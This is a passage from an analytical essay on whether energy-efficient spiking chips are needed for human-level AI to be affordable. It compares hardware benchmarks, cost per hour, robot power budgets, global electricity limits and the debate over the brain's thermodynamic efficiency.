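Conventional supercomputers have run much larger networks. In December 2024, a team led by Fudan University published a simulation with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Each GPU held about 3.4 billion synapses, 30 times as many as a Loihi 2 chip in Hala Point. The simulation ran dozens of times slower than a living brain. In November 2025, a team that included the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with ordinary processors. It had only about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it modelled the neurons' branches and the currents in them.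 It also ran slower than real time.

For simulations as large as a human brain, researchers have used clocked chips with plenty of memory, and have accepted that these run slowly and use a lot of electricity. Spiking machines are much more attractive for a network that fits on them and has to run in real time.

### What the three kinds of test have in common

In language, audio and brain simulation, spiking chips do best when a small network handles one stream of input and must respond immediately. A GPU doing this work is mostly idle but still uses a lot of power. Its energy per answer falls sharply when it can process many inputs together, whether they are the tokens of a long prompt, 256 recordings or 128 spoken digits. In two of those three cases, the GPU becomes more energy-efficient than Loihi 2.

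The tests rarely include a clocked chip built for the same task, which is the comparison that matters most for the disagreement between Byrnes and Garcia. The closest examples are NorthPole, Liu's FPGA without skipping and the Aachen cluster. All three beat GPUs or ordinary processors by a wide margin without a spiking chip, which suggests that much of the advantage in the Loihi 2 tests comes from specialisation and nearby memory. The digit recogniser is the most likely exception, but nobody has run it on a clocked chip built for that task.

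The networks are also tiny by the standard of human-level AI. The largest one measured on Loihi 2 in these tests has 370 million weights, and a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has about 270,000 times as many connections.

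## What makes a human-level AI affordable

A human-level AI is affordable for a job if it costs the employer less per hour of work than the wage of a person who could do the same job. Energy matters to the employer only as part of that cost. An hour of work means the amount a person does in an hour, so an AI that takes two hours to do a one-hour job must cost less than half the wage for each hour it runs. The limit is lower for a cashier's job than for an engineer's because cashiers earn less.

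The hourly cost has four main parts:

cost per hour = electricity + chips and servers ÷ hours of use + buildings ÷ hours of use + development ÷ hours worked by all copies

Development covers research and training. It can be the largest part of the cost or a negligible one, depending on how many copies are running. If a company spends $10 billion on a system and then runs a million copies around the clock for a year, development adds $1.14 to the hourly cost of each copy. With 10,000 copies, it adds $114. Spiking hardware could affect all four parts of the cost, but people usually recommend it to reduce the first.

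### How much inefficiency a wage can pay for

Byrnes's remark that a computer could be some 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain covers only electricity. A brain uses 20 watts. A machine that uses 1,000 times as much draws 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. One that uses 10,000 times as much draws 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour.

He was comparing this with his local minimum wage, so the round number is a little generous. At a wage of $15 an hour, electricity alone reaches the limit at 7,500 times the brain's power, and there are other costs to cover. If electricity is a tenth of the total, the limit is 750 times the brain's power, or 15 kilowatts, which is still enough to run about ten current accelerators with their cooling.

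### What an hour on an accelerator costs

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives most of the numbers for a fuller estimate. NVIDIA's H100 sold for $34,000 when it came out in 2022. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Leading chips from the V100 onward were used to train frontier models for a median of 3.9 years after release. Many chips work longer on other jobs, so 3.9 years is a conservative estimate of a chip's lifetime.

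Servers, networks and buildings add a lot to the cost of the chips, as Epoch AI warns in its sales data. The table is based on the rough assumptions that servers and networks cost half as much as the chips, that a building costs $12,000 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server. It is also based on the chip being busy all the time and electricity costing 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

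| Part of the cost | Dollars per chip per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.99 | 57% |
| Servers and network | 0.50 | 28% |
| Building, power supply and cooling equipment | 0.13 | 7% |
| Electricity | 0.14 | 8% |
| Total | 1.76 | 100% |

Counting interest, staff and the owner's profit would reduce electricity's share further. Idle time would also reduce it, because an unused chip still loses value but uses much less power.

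A chip that used a tenth of the energy for the same work would cut the electricity to about one cent and the total by 7%. It would also need less cooling and a smaller power supply, which would make the building cheaper. If the building's cost fell tenfold too, which is optimistic, the total would fall by 14%, to $1.52. Over 3.9 years, that would save about $8,200 per chip, roughly half of it from electricity. If the efficient chip cost $10,000 more, a buyer would be better off with the inefficient one.

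Rental prices also suggest that electricity would be a small part of the cost. In a footnote to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes noted that anyone could rent eight connected A100 GPUs for under $10 an hour in 2023. Eight A100s draw about 3.2 kilowatts, which costs about 32 cents an hour. Even if cooling and servers doubled that, electricity would be about 6% of a $10 rent. Byrnes added that an unlimited supply of AIs as capable as John von Neumann, at $10 an hour each, would transform the world even if hardware never improved again.

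At $1.76 an hour each, a wage of $25 an hour pays for 14 accelerators. Whether that is enough depends on how much computation and memory a human-level AI needs, and estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten. Byrnes's low case needs one gaming card. Storing 10¹⁴ weights of 4 bits each takes 174 Rubin GPUs, which would cost at least $306 an hour at the same rate, and probably more because newer chips tend to cost more and draw more power. About 13 copies of the AI would have to share the stored weights to bring each one under $25 an hour. If every copy learned separately, each would need its own weights, and the system would be too expensive for most jobs. A tenfold energy saving would help very little, since most of the $306 pays for memory capacity and the silicon around it. Keeping all the weights on the processors themselves takes many more chips.

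### Whether energy is a binding constraint

In a 2022 post on the brain's efficiency, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the practical physical limits on energy use, that matching it will probably require brain-like hardware, and that AGI will therefore become more like the brain over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that the rest didn't follow from the brain being near those limits. Nobody would care that an AI used 10,000 times as much energy as von Neumann, he wrote, if it was smarter than him in every way and thought 1,000 times faster.

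Kokotajlo argued that energy made up less than 10% of the cost of computing, so chip designers could waste it in exchange for speed or cheaper manufacture. He compared energy with cheese. An AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second wouldn't be viable, so cheese is in some sense a constraint, but it doesn't influence how anyone designs an AI.

Cannell expected an early AGI to need about 1,000 GPUs, which would run about 1,000 copies of the same mind at once and draw a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy. He estimated that electricity and cooling would cost $2,000 a year per copy. Renting the hardware for one copy would cost about $5,000 a year, including electricity, from a marketplace for cheap GPUs, and at least four times as much from a commercial provider.

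Electricity is therefore 40% of the cost at the cheap price and 10% at the commercial price, so the tenfold saving in electricity would cut the total bill by 36% and 9% respectively. Kokotajlo's figure of under 10% holds for expensive data-centre hardware but can be badly wrong for hardware sold or rented at close to cost.

Even so, neither rent makes the AI unaffordable. At $20,000 a year, a copy that works all the time costs $2.28 an hour. Kokotajlo said this didn't look like a taut constraint, meaning one that would stop or redirect the project. Cannell answered that energy accounts for only about 0.1% of the cost of a human worker, so an AGI can't be 10,000 times less efficient and still compete. That percentage is about right for a worker who earns $10 an hour and whose whole body uses 100 watts. It means an AGI could be about 1,000 times less efficient before its energy cost as much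 as the worker. Cannell estimates that GPUs would be only about 100 times less efficient than the brain.

Cannell's stronger argument was about competition between machines. He compared a conventional design that runs 1,000 copies of one mind at human speed with a neuromorphic design that, for the same price, runs 1,000 copies of each of 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed. He is right that nobody would buy the conventional design in that case, but the comparison assumes an enormous advantage in total cost, and no test of a real spiking chip has shown one near that scale. His neuromorphic design also would not have to use spikes.

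Cannell and Kokotajlo then found they disagreed less than they had thought. Cannell expected the first AGIs to run on GPUs and later ones to move to neuromorphic or processing-in-memory hardware as ordinary chips stopped improving. Kokotajlo said he wouldn't have objected if the post had said that. Another commenter observed that neither considered energy a tight constraint on the first human-level AGI.

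For the later stage, the question is whether electricity's share will grow. It would grow if chips became cheap to buy and stayed useful for longer, which might happen if progress slowed and NVIDIA faced more competition. With a $6,800 chip that lasts ten years, servers that last as long, and the other assumptions unchanged, the hourly cost falls to 54 cents and electricity makes up 26% of it. The tenfold energy saving would then reduce the total by up to 45%, including the savings on the building. That hasn't started to happen, since the watts consumed per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, according to Epoch AI. Energy efficiency and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. (A shortage of electricity is a separate problem from its price, and matters most for very large numbers of AIs.)

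### The case that running costs will stay too high

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiplied the chances of ten steps they considered necessary. The least likely step, at 16%, was that the cost of running an AI with human abilities would fall below $25 an hour.

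Their pessimism comes from the amount of computation they assume. By one critic's summary, they assume that reproducing each spike that reaches a synapse takes 1 million to 10 million operations, where Byrnes allows one. With 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, that is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which would take about 5,700 to 57,000 Rubin GPUs at the 8-bit speed NVIDIA lists. Even at $1.76 per GPU-hour, they would cost $10,000 to $100,000 an hour, 400 to 4,000 times too much.

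If biology fixes the number of operations, only better hardware can close that gap. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, and at that rate it would take 22 to 30 years to get from today's prices to $25. Given their starting point, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasonably doubted that this would happen by 2043. But Carlsmith's central estimate is only about 6% of the arithmetic one Rubin GPU can do, and he thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more operations than the top of this range.

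If the high count were right, spiking hardware wouldn't make human-level AI affordable. The spiking chips built so far would be about as unsuitable as GPUs. Chips such as TrueNorth save energy by handling a synaptic event with roughly one addition. If intelligence depended on a million operations inside each event, these chips would leave out nearly all of them.

Cost is also only one of the estimate's ten steps. If that step were certain, the overall estimate would rise only from 0.4% to about 2.5%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that anyone would invent the necessary algorithms, cheap robots and fast ways to learn. A reader can reject the $25 calculation and still agree with much of their reasoning on the other steps.

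*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) argues that the brain's structure, a three-dimensional network of about 86 billion nodes that all work in parallel without a clock, creates three barriers to scaling AGI on machines with separate memory and processors. It proposes chips that combine neuromorphic designs with light-based circuits. The mismatch between the brain's structure and conventional chips matters for reproducing the brain's network node by node, but an engineer who only wants the same abilities can choose a different network that suits the chip, as the builders of language models have done.

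Even for a node-by-node copy, the brain's slowness partly offsets the mismatch between brains and GPUs. GPUs with enough memory to hold the copy's weights can read them far more often than the copy requires. Moving spikes between GPUs might be a harder problem.

Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI responded to similar warnings about the limits of digital computation in 2025, arguing that the industry vastly underuses the chips it already has. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that designing software and hardware together can deliver the next tenfold improvement. Together AI sells computing time on GPUs, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But published tests also show chips running far below capacity. In the Loihi 2 comparison, for example, the H100 ran at less than 1% of the speed its memory allowed.

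### Prices and abilities in 2026

Frontier AI already runs on hardware that is inadequate according to these arguments. Epoch AI notes that every frontier product, from chatbots to image generators, uses specialised AI chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These chips are all clocked digital accelerators.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). This is the trend in the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent per question. This 750-fold fall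 was much steeper than the average trend.

Cheaper hardware explains little of this. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, which leaves a factor of almost ten for everything else. Better training, smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and lower profit margins could all contribute. The fuller report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at 47% a quarter. At that rate, prices drop by 14% in about three weeks, which is as much as the tenfold energy saving would cut them in the optimistic version of the calculation above.

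The trend applies to scores that AI has already reached, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls somewhat more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and that running the frontier models of the day costs 3 to 18 times more each year. Newer systems do harder tasks and use more computation on each. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has warned that the cost of the longest tasks agents can do may be growing faster than the length of those tasks. The first human-level system could therefore be very expensive and become cheap later. If it cost $1,000 an hour at first, a 13-fold annual fall would bring it to $25 in about 17 months, and a fivefold one in about two years and four months. Nobody knows whether the cost of doing a whole job would fall as the cost of reaching an exam score has.

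Current prices give some idea of how affordable a capable system is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest generally available model, released in November 2026, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The newsletter item *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 tokens a second for an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 5. At that speed, Fable 5.2 would produce about 190,000 output tokens in an hour of continuous writing, which would cost $7.60.

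Reading adds to an agent's cost. If the agent stops 100 times in the hour to use a tool and rereads 200,000 tokens of earlier work each time, that adds $4 at Anthropic's reduced rate of 20 cents per million tokens. Another 250,000 tokens of new material add $2, bringing the total to about $14. One agent is then cheaper than a $25 worker per hour of clock time. But Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and a thousand working at the same rate would cost about $14,000 an hour.

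The value of what the employer gets for this is harder to estimate. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the next-highest score in Anthropic's table. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%.

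An AI that fails more often than it succeeds can still save money. Suppose a professional would charge $400 for a ten-hour project. The employer pays $50 for an AI attempt and $40 for an hour of checking, then hires the professional if the attempt fails, which happens 58.7% of the time. The average cost is 50 + 40 + 0.587 × 400 = $325, or 19% less than hiring the professional from the start. The saving disappears if checking takes more than about three hours or the checker misses expensive mistakes.

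Clocked chips already run affordable AI for some work, but this doesn't yet test the strong claim that human-level AI will be unaffordable without spiking hardware. Most of the freelance projects still failed. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Cheaper computation might help, since an agent could check its work more often or try several approaches. But the price of today's models can't rule out that the last stretch to full human ability will need 1,000 times as much computation.

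Some employers already find AI too expensive. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an NVIDIA executive said AI cost more than employees. Keith Lee of the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence told the magazine that hardware and energy costs still made AI less cost-efficient than human labour, but he called this "a short-term mismatch". A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. It also cited a warning from the research firm Gartner that AI won't get cheaper for companies even if the cost of running models falls by 90%, because agents use far more tokens per task and providers are unlikely to pass on the full saving.

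These reports show that total spending can rise while prices fall, but they don't show the cost of an hour's worth of human work. Uber's engineers may have overspent because the tools were useful or because they ran agents wastefully, and the budget figure alone isn't enough to tell which. Gartner's warning counts against the idea that efficient chips alone will make AI affordable, and it applies to spiking chips as much as to GPUs.

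### The cost of a new kind of chip

Even if a spiking chip saved energy, its developer would have to pay for the design before selling any chips. NVIDIA and AMD have tens of thousands of employees, and designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that a large chip on a 5-nanometre process costs about $540 million to design, including its software. Companies can spend less by reusing existing circuits or choosing an older process, as most makers of spiking chips have done.

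The design cost per chip falls as more chips are made. Spread over 10,000 chips, $540 million is $54,000 per chip, more than the whole price of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Over that many chips, the same design would cost $675 per chip.

On the earlier estimate, an efficient newcomer would need to sell about 66,000 chips for the savings to cover a $540 million design. This assumes that each chip replaces an ordinary accelerator, costs the same to make and saves its owner $8,200 in electricity and buildings. If we count only the electricity savings, it would need to sell about 125,000. Sparxity has made more than 70,000 chips across three designs, so the number isn't out of reach, and it is a small fraction of the market for AI chips. If a spiking chip offered a tenfold energy saving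 on frontier models at no extra cost, design costs wouldn't keep it out of the market for long.

It also has to run those models as well as the incumbent does, which is harder. Programmers have spent years on libraries and compilers for GPUs, and every improvement makes the next buyer more likely to choose a GPU. A newcomer starts with slow software, and customers may not wait for it to improve as much as SpiNNaker's did. The models also keep changing, so a chip that takes more than a year to design has to suit algorithms that researchers hadn't invented when the work began. This favours flexible hardware.

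Design tools also support clocked circuits better, so engineers who build asynchronous or analogue circuits have to do more of the layout and checking themselves. This is a bigger disadvantage for designs like TrueNorth than for spiking chips that use a clock, such as SpiNNaker2.

Newcomers also need to book the same factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Chips that keep a model's weights on board avoid the memory shortage, but a large model needs so many more of them that they make the shortage of factory capacity worse.

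Garcia's side can fairly reply that specialised chips have displaced general ones before. Neural network researchers moved from ordinary processors to GPUs. Google built its TPU for neural networks even though GPUs already had a large lead in software, and it now ships more AI chips than any company except NVIDIA. The shift was faster in Bitcoin mining. Miners began with ordinary processors in 2009 and soon moved to GPUs, and from 2013 ASICs made both unprofitable.

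Cryptocurrency mining comes closest to a market where energy costs alone determine which hardware is worth using. The calculation never changes, so designers can build it permanently into the chip, and a miner with inefficient hardware can spend more on electricity than the mining earns. The market for human-level AI could become similar if the algorithms stopped changing much and hardware became cheap. The tenfold energy saving would then be worth far more than it is now, and companies would pay for unfamiliar designs to get it.

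Both examples fit Byrnes's prediction at least as well as Garcia's. The TPU and the mining chip are clocked digital ASICs. Google could move existing networks to its TPU without changing what their units send each other, and a mining chip performs the same calculation as the processor it replaced. A spiking chip would also require changing the network, so it would have to save enough compared with the next ASIC, rather than today's GPU, to justify that change.

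## Robots and very large numbers of AIs

Electricity makes up a small part of what an hour of AI work costs, so an employer can usually afford to waste some. That changes when there is no more electricity to buy. A robot away from its charger has only what is left in its battery, and a large enough population of AIs would need more than the world's power stations produce.

### The power budget of a humanoid robot

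*Stay Seated* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot that learned to move around on an office chair, includes a useful measurement. The robot drew 111 watts from its battery while standing still and 101 watts while sitting. Its battery holds 421 watt-hours, enough for 3.8 hours of standing. (Each figure comes from a single one-minute trial and covers everything on the robot, including its existing computer.)

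Robots that do physical work use more power. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026). Hawkins (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Batteries*, cites the same range from the battery maker LG Energy Solution and compares it with industrial shifts of eight to twelve hours. A robot that emptied the 421-watt-hour battery in two hours would draw about 211 watts.

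The table shows how powering a human-level AI would affect such a robot. The last column gives the weight of the extra batteries needed to run only the AI's computer for eight hours. These weights are based on the battery in *ToddlerBot* (2025), a small open-source humanoid. That battery stores about 74 watt-hours and weighs 330 grams.

| Power of the AI's computer | Runtime, standing | Runtime, working | Extra battery for eight hours |
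|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 hours | 2 hours | None |
| 20 W | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.7 kg |
| 200 W | 1.4 hours | 1 hour | 7 kg |
| 2,000 W | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 71 kg |

One Rubin GPU needs a little over two kilowatts in a data centre, including its share of the cooling. A robot can't carry the extra batteries needed to supply that much power, because they would weigh more than UBTech's entire 59.3 kg Walker S3 humanoid.

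The Walker S3 humanoid shows roughly how much computing a robot can carry now. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) puts its on-board computing at 2,070 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA lists the same number for Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots that draws 40 to 130 watts, so the Walker S3 may well use one. NVIDIA counts 4-bit operations and assumes that half the weights are zero. Without that assumption, the number is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

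Memory bandwidth is the harder problem. Jetson Thor has 128 GB of memory, enough for the 100 GB model in Byrnes's cautious estimate, but it can read only 273 GB a second. If each step reads the whole model, it could run 2.7 steps a second, and a robot running a single copy can't spread those reads over many users. If 10 GB were enough, it could run 27 steps a second.

A computer of around 200 watts is therefore workable but inconvenient, because it halves the robot's working time between charges. How much that matters depends on how easily the robot can recharge. The Walker S3 can swap batteries without shutting down. Agility Robotics is designing its Digit 5 to work for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, and for more than 20 hours a day in total, according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026). If the 211-watt robot could charge that fast, it would work 91% of the time. If its computer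 slept during charging, it would still work 84% of the time with a 200-watt computer, but less than half the time with a 2-kilowatt one.

Chip efficiency matters much more in a robot than in a data centre. In the language-model test, Loihi 2 used about half as much energy per token as a Jetson board. Halving the power of a 200-watt computer would extend the robot's working time from 62 minutes to 81, and cutting the power to 20 watts would extend it to 110 minutes.

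### Computing at a distance

A robot can also run most of its AI on a remote computer. It sends compressed video over a radio link, which takes a few watts, and receives instructions. The remote computer can use kilowatts without draining the robot's battery. If it serves thousands of robots with the same model, it can batch their requests.

Delay rules out controlling a robot's balance from a distant data centre. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a program sends new target positions to the joints of a walking Unitree G1 every 20 milliseconds. Some robots correct their balance hundreds of times a second, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away takes 10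 milliseconds, half the G1's time between commands, before counting the radio link, the network equipment or the computation.

An interruption is worse than a steady delay, because a robot that starts to tip over falls faster and faster. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, an uncorrected lean of one degree grows to almost three degrees in half a second and about 14 degrees in one second.

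A robot doesn't need a human-level AI to balance. ToddlerBot's computer and camera together use about 15 watts, compared with an estimated 60 for its motors when walking. Slower decisions can be made over a network. People take about 150 milliseconds to recognise what is in a picture, so a robot loses little by waiting 100 milliseconds for a remote model to choose which box it should lift next. A sensible design keeps balance and emergency stops on the robot and runs the large model elsewhere. If the connection drops, the robot puts down its load and waits.

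Waiting is acceptable in a warehouse, but much less so underwater, on another planet, in a collapsed building, or anywhere an enemy can jam the radio. UBTech intends the Walker S3 for trials in mines, among other places, and radio signals often travel poorly underground. Garcia's claim is most convincing for robots that need human-level judgement in places like these, where they can't count on a connection. But such work is a small part of what people do, and the robots need an efficient computer, which doesn't have to be a spiking one.

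### Where spiking chips already work

Spiking chips have succeeded most clearly in tiny sensors that have to stay on all the time. SynSense's Speck chip combines a spiking processor with an event camera, whose pixels report only when their brightness changes, so a still scene produces almost no data. This suits a spiking chip unusually well, because the input already arrives as separate events and the chip has nothing to do between them. Speck draws about 0.42 milliwatts when nothing is happening and 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks, according to figures that Xu and colleagues cite in their work on spiking language models. A 0.7 watt-hour coin cell could in principle run it for about six weeks at 0.7 milliwatts and two days at 15 milliwatts.

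Innatera, a Dutch company, designs its spiking microcontrollers for similar low-power sensor work, according to Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026). These products fit Byrnes's 2020 impression that most people in the field were trying to build low-power sensors.

Spiking chips have also controlled moving machines. In 2024, Federico Paredes-Vallés and colleagues at Delft University of Technology flew a small drone with an event camera and Intel's first Loihi chip. The spiking network estimated the drone's motion and issued commands 200 times a second, which let the drone hover, land and fly sideways. Loihi drew 0.94 watts when idle and only 7 to 12 milliwatts more when it ran the network so, as in the audio tests, nearly all the power went into keeping the chip on.

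Other results are further from use in robots than they sound. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* covers a 2026 chip modelled on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The chip responds only to unexpected signals. Its reported test was a simulation on heart recordings and didn't involve motor control. In the simulation, it flagged irregular beats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a heartbeat, which is a good result for a heart monitor.

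All of these tasks are far simpler than human-level cognition. The networks detect motion or recognise a few patterns, and none of them plans or holds a conversation. The drone's vision network has 28,800 neurons, and the brain has about 3 million times as many. The power saved on these tasks is also too small to matter to a humanoid. If Speck replaced a vision circuit that used one watt, the standing robot in *Stay Seated* would run for about two minutes longer.

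### Electricity for a billion AIs

A billion AIs as efficient as the brain would need 20 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors. If each used 1,000 times the brain's power, they would need 20 terawatts. The world generated about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 3.5 terawatts, so the AIs would need almost six times as much electricity as the world generates.

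The table shows how many AIs different amounts of power could run. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024. The 1-kilowatt row uses Cannell's estimate for a brain-sized model on GPUs.

| Power per AI | On the electricity of all data centres in 2024 | On 10% of the world's electricity | On all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 2.4 billion | 18 billion | 175 billion |
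| 200 W | 240 million | 1.8 billion | 18 billion |
| 1 kW | 47 million | 350 million | 3.5 billion |
| 20 kW | 2.4 million | 18 million | 175 million |

If AIs can't easily get more than about 10% of the world's electricity, efficiency starts to limit their number at around 18 million if each uses 20 kilowatts, or 350 million if each uses 1 kilowatt. The supply also grows slowly, by about 4% in 2024, or 140 gigawatts of average power. If AIs used all of that growth, the world could add 140 million one-kilowatt AIs a year, or 7 million 20-kilowatt ones.

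In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the post that Kokotajlo criticised, Cannell wrote that the world could support billions of AIs at 1 kilowatt each without a dramatic increase in power production. That is too optimistic if he meant electricity, since 3.5 billion of them would use all the electricity the world produces. He expected better software and neuromorphic hardware to eventually reduce the power each AI needs to about 10 watts, which would allow up to a trillion AIs.

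With today's chips, the cost of hardware would limit the number of AIs before electricity did. An AI that draws 20 kilowatts would run on about 14 current accelerators. A billion such AIs would need 14 billion accelerators, which at the H100's launch price would cost about $480 trillion, roughly four times the world's yearly economic output. Electricity can become the tighter limit only if chips get much cheaper while their power use stays high.

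Batching would cut the energy per AI if many AIs shared the same weights. Copies that each learn separately would have different weights, so they couldn't be batched this way and would gain the most from storing weights beside the circuits that do the arithmetic.

### The least energy a computation can use

Physics sets a minimum for erasing information. Before the erasure, a stored bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before. The lost distinction has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that the heat is at least

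E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain spends about 0.2 picojoules on each synaptic event, which would pay for erasing some 70 million bits.

Reliable switches need more energy than Landauer's minimum, at least in ordinary designs. A switch holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes pushes it over. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. With a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single electrons), the chance is about 2%. With a barrier of 1 electronvolt, it is around 10⁻¹⁷, but a switch that loses all of that energy as heat each time it switches uses about 55 times Landauer's minimum.

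Moving a bit is a separate matter. A wire on a chip carries a bit by changing its voltage, and together with its surroundings the wire acts as a capacitor that has to charge or discharge. The average energy per bit is

E = ½ · C · V²

where C is the capacitance, which grows with the wire's length, and V is the voltage. The factor of one half is there because only about every second bit differs from the one before. For a wire with 89 femtofarads per millimetre at half a volt, this gives 11 femtojoules (fJ, a thousandth of a picojoule) per millimetre. Real chips use roughly 10 to 100 fJ. At 100 fJ, moving eight bits over 3 centimetres takes 24 pJ, the same as the estimate for reading a byte from high-bandwidth memory.

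### Cannell's argument that efficient AI must resemble a brain

Cannell uses limits of this kind to estimate the least power a brain could run on. He treats a synaptic event as an analogue multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. Analogue circuits represent a number as an amount of charge, and the random noise in N charged particles is about √N. Telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles, and Cannell allows 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, 10¹⁴ events a second take about 0.16 watts, near the bottom of his range of 0.1 to 1 watt.

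For wiring, he assumes that sending a signal uses the energy of one reliable bit for every nanometre or so it travels. That comes to about 100 fJ per millimetre, or about 1 watt for the brain's roughly one million kilometres of fibres. Since he puts the brain's power at 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit.

GPUs are much less energy-efficient than the brain because they store weights away from where they compute with them. Cannell calculated that moving every weight of a brain-sized network 3 centimetres, 100 times a second, would take 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps its weights in place and moves only the neurons' outputs, which are about 10,000 times fewer. He expected smaller transistors to improve energy efficiency only perhaps threefold over the GPUs of 2021. He therefore expected AI that approaches the brain's efficiency to need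 hardware, circuits and learned software like the brain's.

Cannell's wire limit drew the strongest technical objections. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, points out that engineers could choose a lower voltage for the wires. They use about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit reliably. Since the energy depends on the square of the voltage, it would fall by a factor of about 500,000. This would take billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch, and Byrnes doesn't expect either soon. He thinks it is a coincidence that Cannell's limit comes close to the energy that real chips use.

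One contestant in a small prize contest for checking Cannell's claims calculated that 100 metres of coaxial cable could lose as little as 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. The cable is far too thick for a chip, so the calculation refutes Cannell's claim as a law of nature but not as an engineering rule of thumb. The organiser wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that he had moved from sympathy with Cannell's view to being "much more skeptical", though he still found many of the design trade-offs sensible.

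In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the pseudonymous author DaemonicSigil, another winner, objected to the estimates for reliability and multiplication. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy in a reliable bit before erasing it. An 8-bit multiplication doesn't have to be analogue, and Landauer's limit for a digital one is about 0.32 electronvolts, thousands of times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which don't recover that energy, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He considers computers that do recover it too speculative to count on.

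Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's report also differ on how efficient the brain is. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert thought the brain's enormous energy needs were a reason to presume that evolution had made it very efficient. He also said that physicists now mostly ignore computing that avoids erasure. Both could be right if the brain is efficient for something biology can build but still uses far more energy than the physical minimum.

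A deeper problem is that Cannell's limit applies only to the brain's own operations. If another algorithm needs a hundredth as many operations, a machine can use a hundred times as much energy on each one and still match the brain's energy use. Cannell thinks such an algorithm is unlikely because deep learning resembles the brain. Byrnes replied in a comment on the post with his argument about fast serial steps, which no brain could have used.

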